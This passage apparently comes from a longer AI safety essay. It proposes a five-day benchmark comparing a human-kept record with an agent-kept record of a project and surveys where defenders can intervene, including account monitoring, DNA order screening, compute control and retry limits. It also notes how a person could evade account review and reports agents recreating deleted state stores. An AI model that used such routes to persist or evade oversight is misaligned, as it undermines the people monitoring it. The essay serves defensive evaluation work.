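The project might be to turn 30 years of handwritten rainfall records into a checked dataset and a public website, in ten stages over five days. Every evening, the software would empty the model's context but leave the finished work on the computer. Both tests would use the same model, tools, computing budget and number of sessions.

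In the person-carried test, the software would also delete any notes the model had written. A person without programming experience would watch each session, keep a notebook, and brief the new session every morning, but she couldn't edit the files herself. In the agent-carried test, the model would receive one instruction on the first day and write its own notes. The harness would restart it each morning with access to those notes.

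Researchers would plant the same problems in both arrangements. One stage might report success without saving anything, a password might change on the third day, and one year of records might appear twice. They would score the project on a separate machine so the model couldn't find the answers.

The difference in success between the two tests would measure how much the project gains or loses when a person carries the state instead of the agent. This difference would reflect the person's judgement as well as her memory, since she may notice that some results look odd. Counting the planted errors each side caught and the work each repeated after a reset would help separate the effects of judgement and memory, and would also give rough values of *p* and *c* for the calculation above.

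If the model completed 60% of projects when a person kept the records and 30% when it kept its own, it would depend heavily on the person. Equal and high success rates would suggest that it could manage without one, at least for this kind of work. If both rates were low, the model probably lacked the skills for the project, and its note-keeping would hardly matter. The model might also do better alone, if the person left out details it would have recorded itself.

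A third test, with the person working alone, would show how much the AI helped her. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. Its uplift ratio divides the result for people with AI by the result for people alone. Its synergy ratio divides the result for people with AI by the better of the other two results. If 20% of people succeeded alone in the example above, uplift would be 60/20 = 3 and synergy would be 60/30 = 2. A large uplift with a synergy ratio below 1 would mean that the AI helped the person but would have done better alone.

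The person-carried test would take the most labor. Vaccaro and colleagues want a 95% chance of detecting any effect large enough to matter for safety, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. Detecting a difference between 60% and 30% with that probability would take roughly 70 runs of each test, so the person-carried test would need about 70 people for five days each. They also advise against treating a non-significant difference as evidence of no difference, so researchers would need to show that any remaining difference is too small to matter.

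These tests would cover the first four rows of the comparison table and a little of the fifth. They leave out money and opposition. The rainfall project also needs no physical work, which makes the comparison easier to interpret but makes the results a poor guide to laboratory work.

### Where defenders can intervene

When a person holds the state, defenders usually can't see the person's notes, but they can see records that others hold. For example, an AI company can review the account history. Six weeks of questions may reveal a project even if a single question, such as one about growing cells, may look ordinary. The person can make this review less effective by spreading questions across several companies, and a model run on the person's own computer leaves no account history.

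Physical supplies are harder to replace. A company that makes DNA can check the customer and the sequence before it ships an order. These checks matter more as written instructions become easier to get. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone. It also notes that an update to the US framework for screening DNA orders, due in August 2025, was still unfinished a year later.

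When software holds the state, defenders can target the stored data, the credentials and the compute, each with a different effect. Banning GTG-1002's accounts cut off only the group's access to the model. Seizing the server that held its files would have removed the record of progress, unless the operators had a backup. The files could also have shown investigators what the group had done, which is much harder to learn when a person keeps the record in their head.

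Defenders can read such records quickly if they have AI too. CSIS reports that Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

When agents hold the state, deleting a store may not be enough, because they can start another. OpenAI's agents started another within days. Controlling compute is more effective, but only as long as one company provides it.

In every arrangement, defenders can also limit retries, for example by locking an account after three failed logins or capping how much of a reagent one customer can buy. In the ten-step example with every failure noticed, cutting the attempts allowed at each step from three to one reduces the chance of finishing from 52% to 0.6%. Few defenders could do that at every step, but the earlier figures show that doing it at even one step greatly reduces the chance of finishing.

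### Do memory features erase the distinction?

The scenario in which a novice keeps the project's state in her own notebook may already be out of date, since memory features and harnesses can keep the record for her. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* points out that AI agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could do far more task-tracking and documentation than human teams do. On this view, the comparison between projects whose state a person holds and projects whose state an agent holds would no longer describe real cases.

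The objection holds for the record of progress. If the novice switches on a memory feature, "resuming from its own notes" becomes the AI's job, so a model that failed the reset test would be somewhat less useful to her than one that passed, though she could still fall back on her notebook. An assessor who marked the table for last year's chatbot would have to mark it again.

The other items, such as reagents, supplier accounts and money, don't move with the record. If the AI company closes the novice's account, the agent may lose both its log and its running model, but she keeps the samples and her reason for wanting them. Closing the account would stop an agent that depended on it for everything.

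The reply is weaker for projects that exist entirely on computers. A harness can hold the record, the passwords and a prepaid cloud account, and restart the model on a schedule. The operator may then do little more than choose the goal and top up the balance. This is close to an agent working alone, but somebody can still trace the bank card, and the operator still has to notice when the money runs out.
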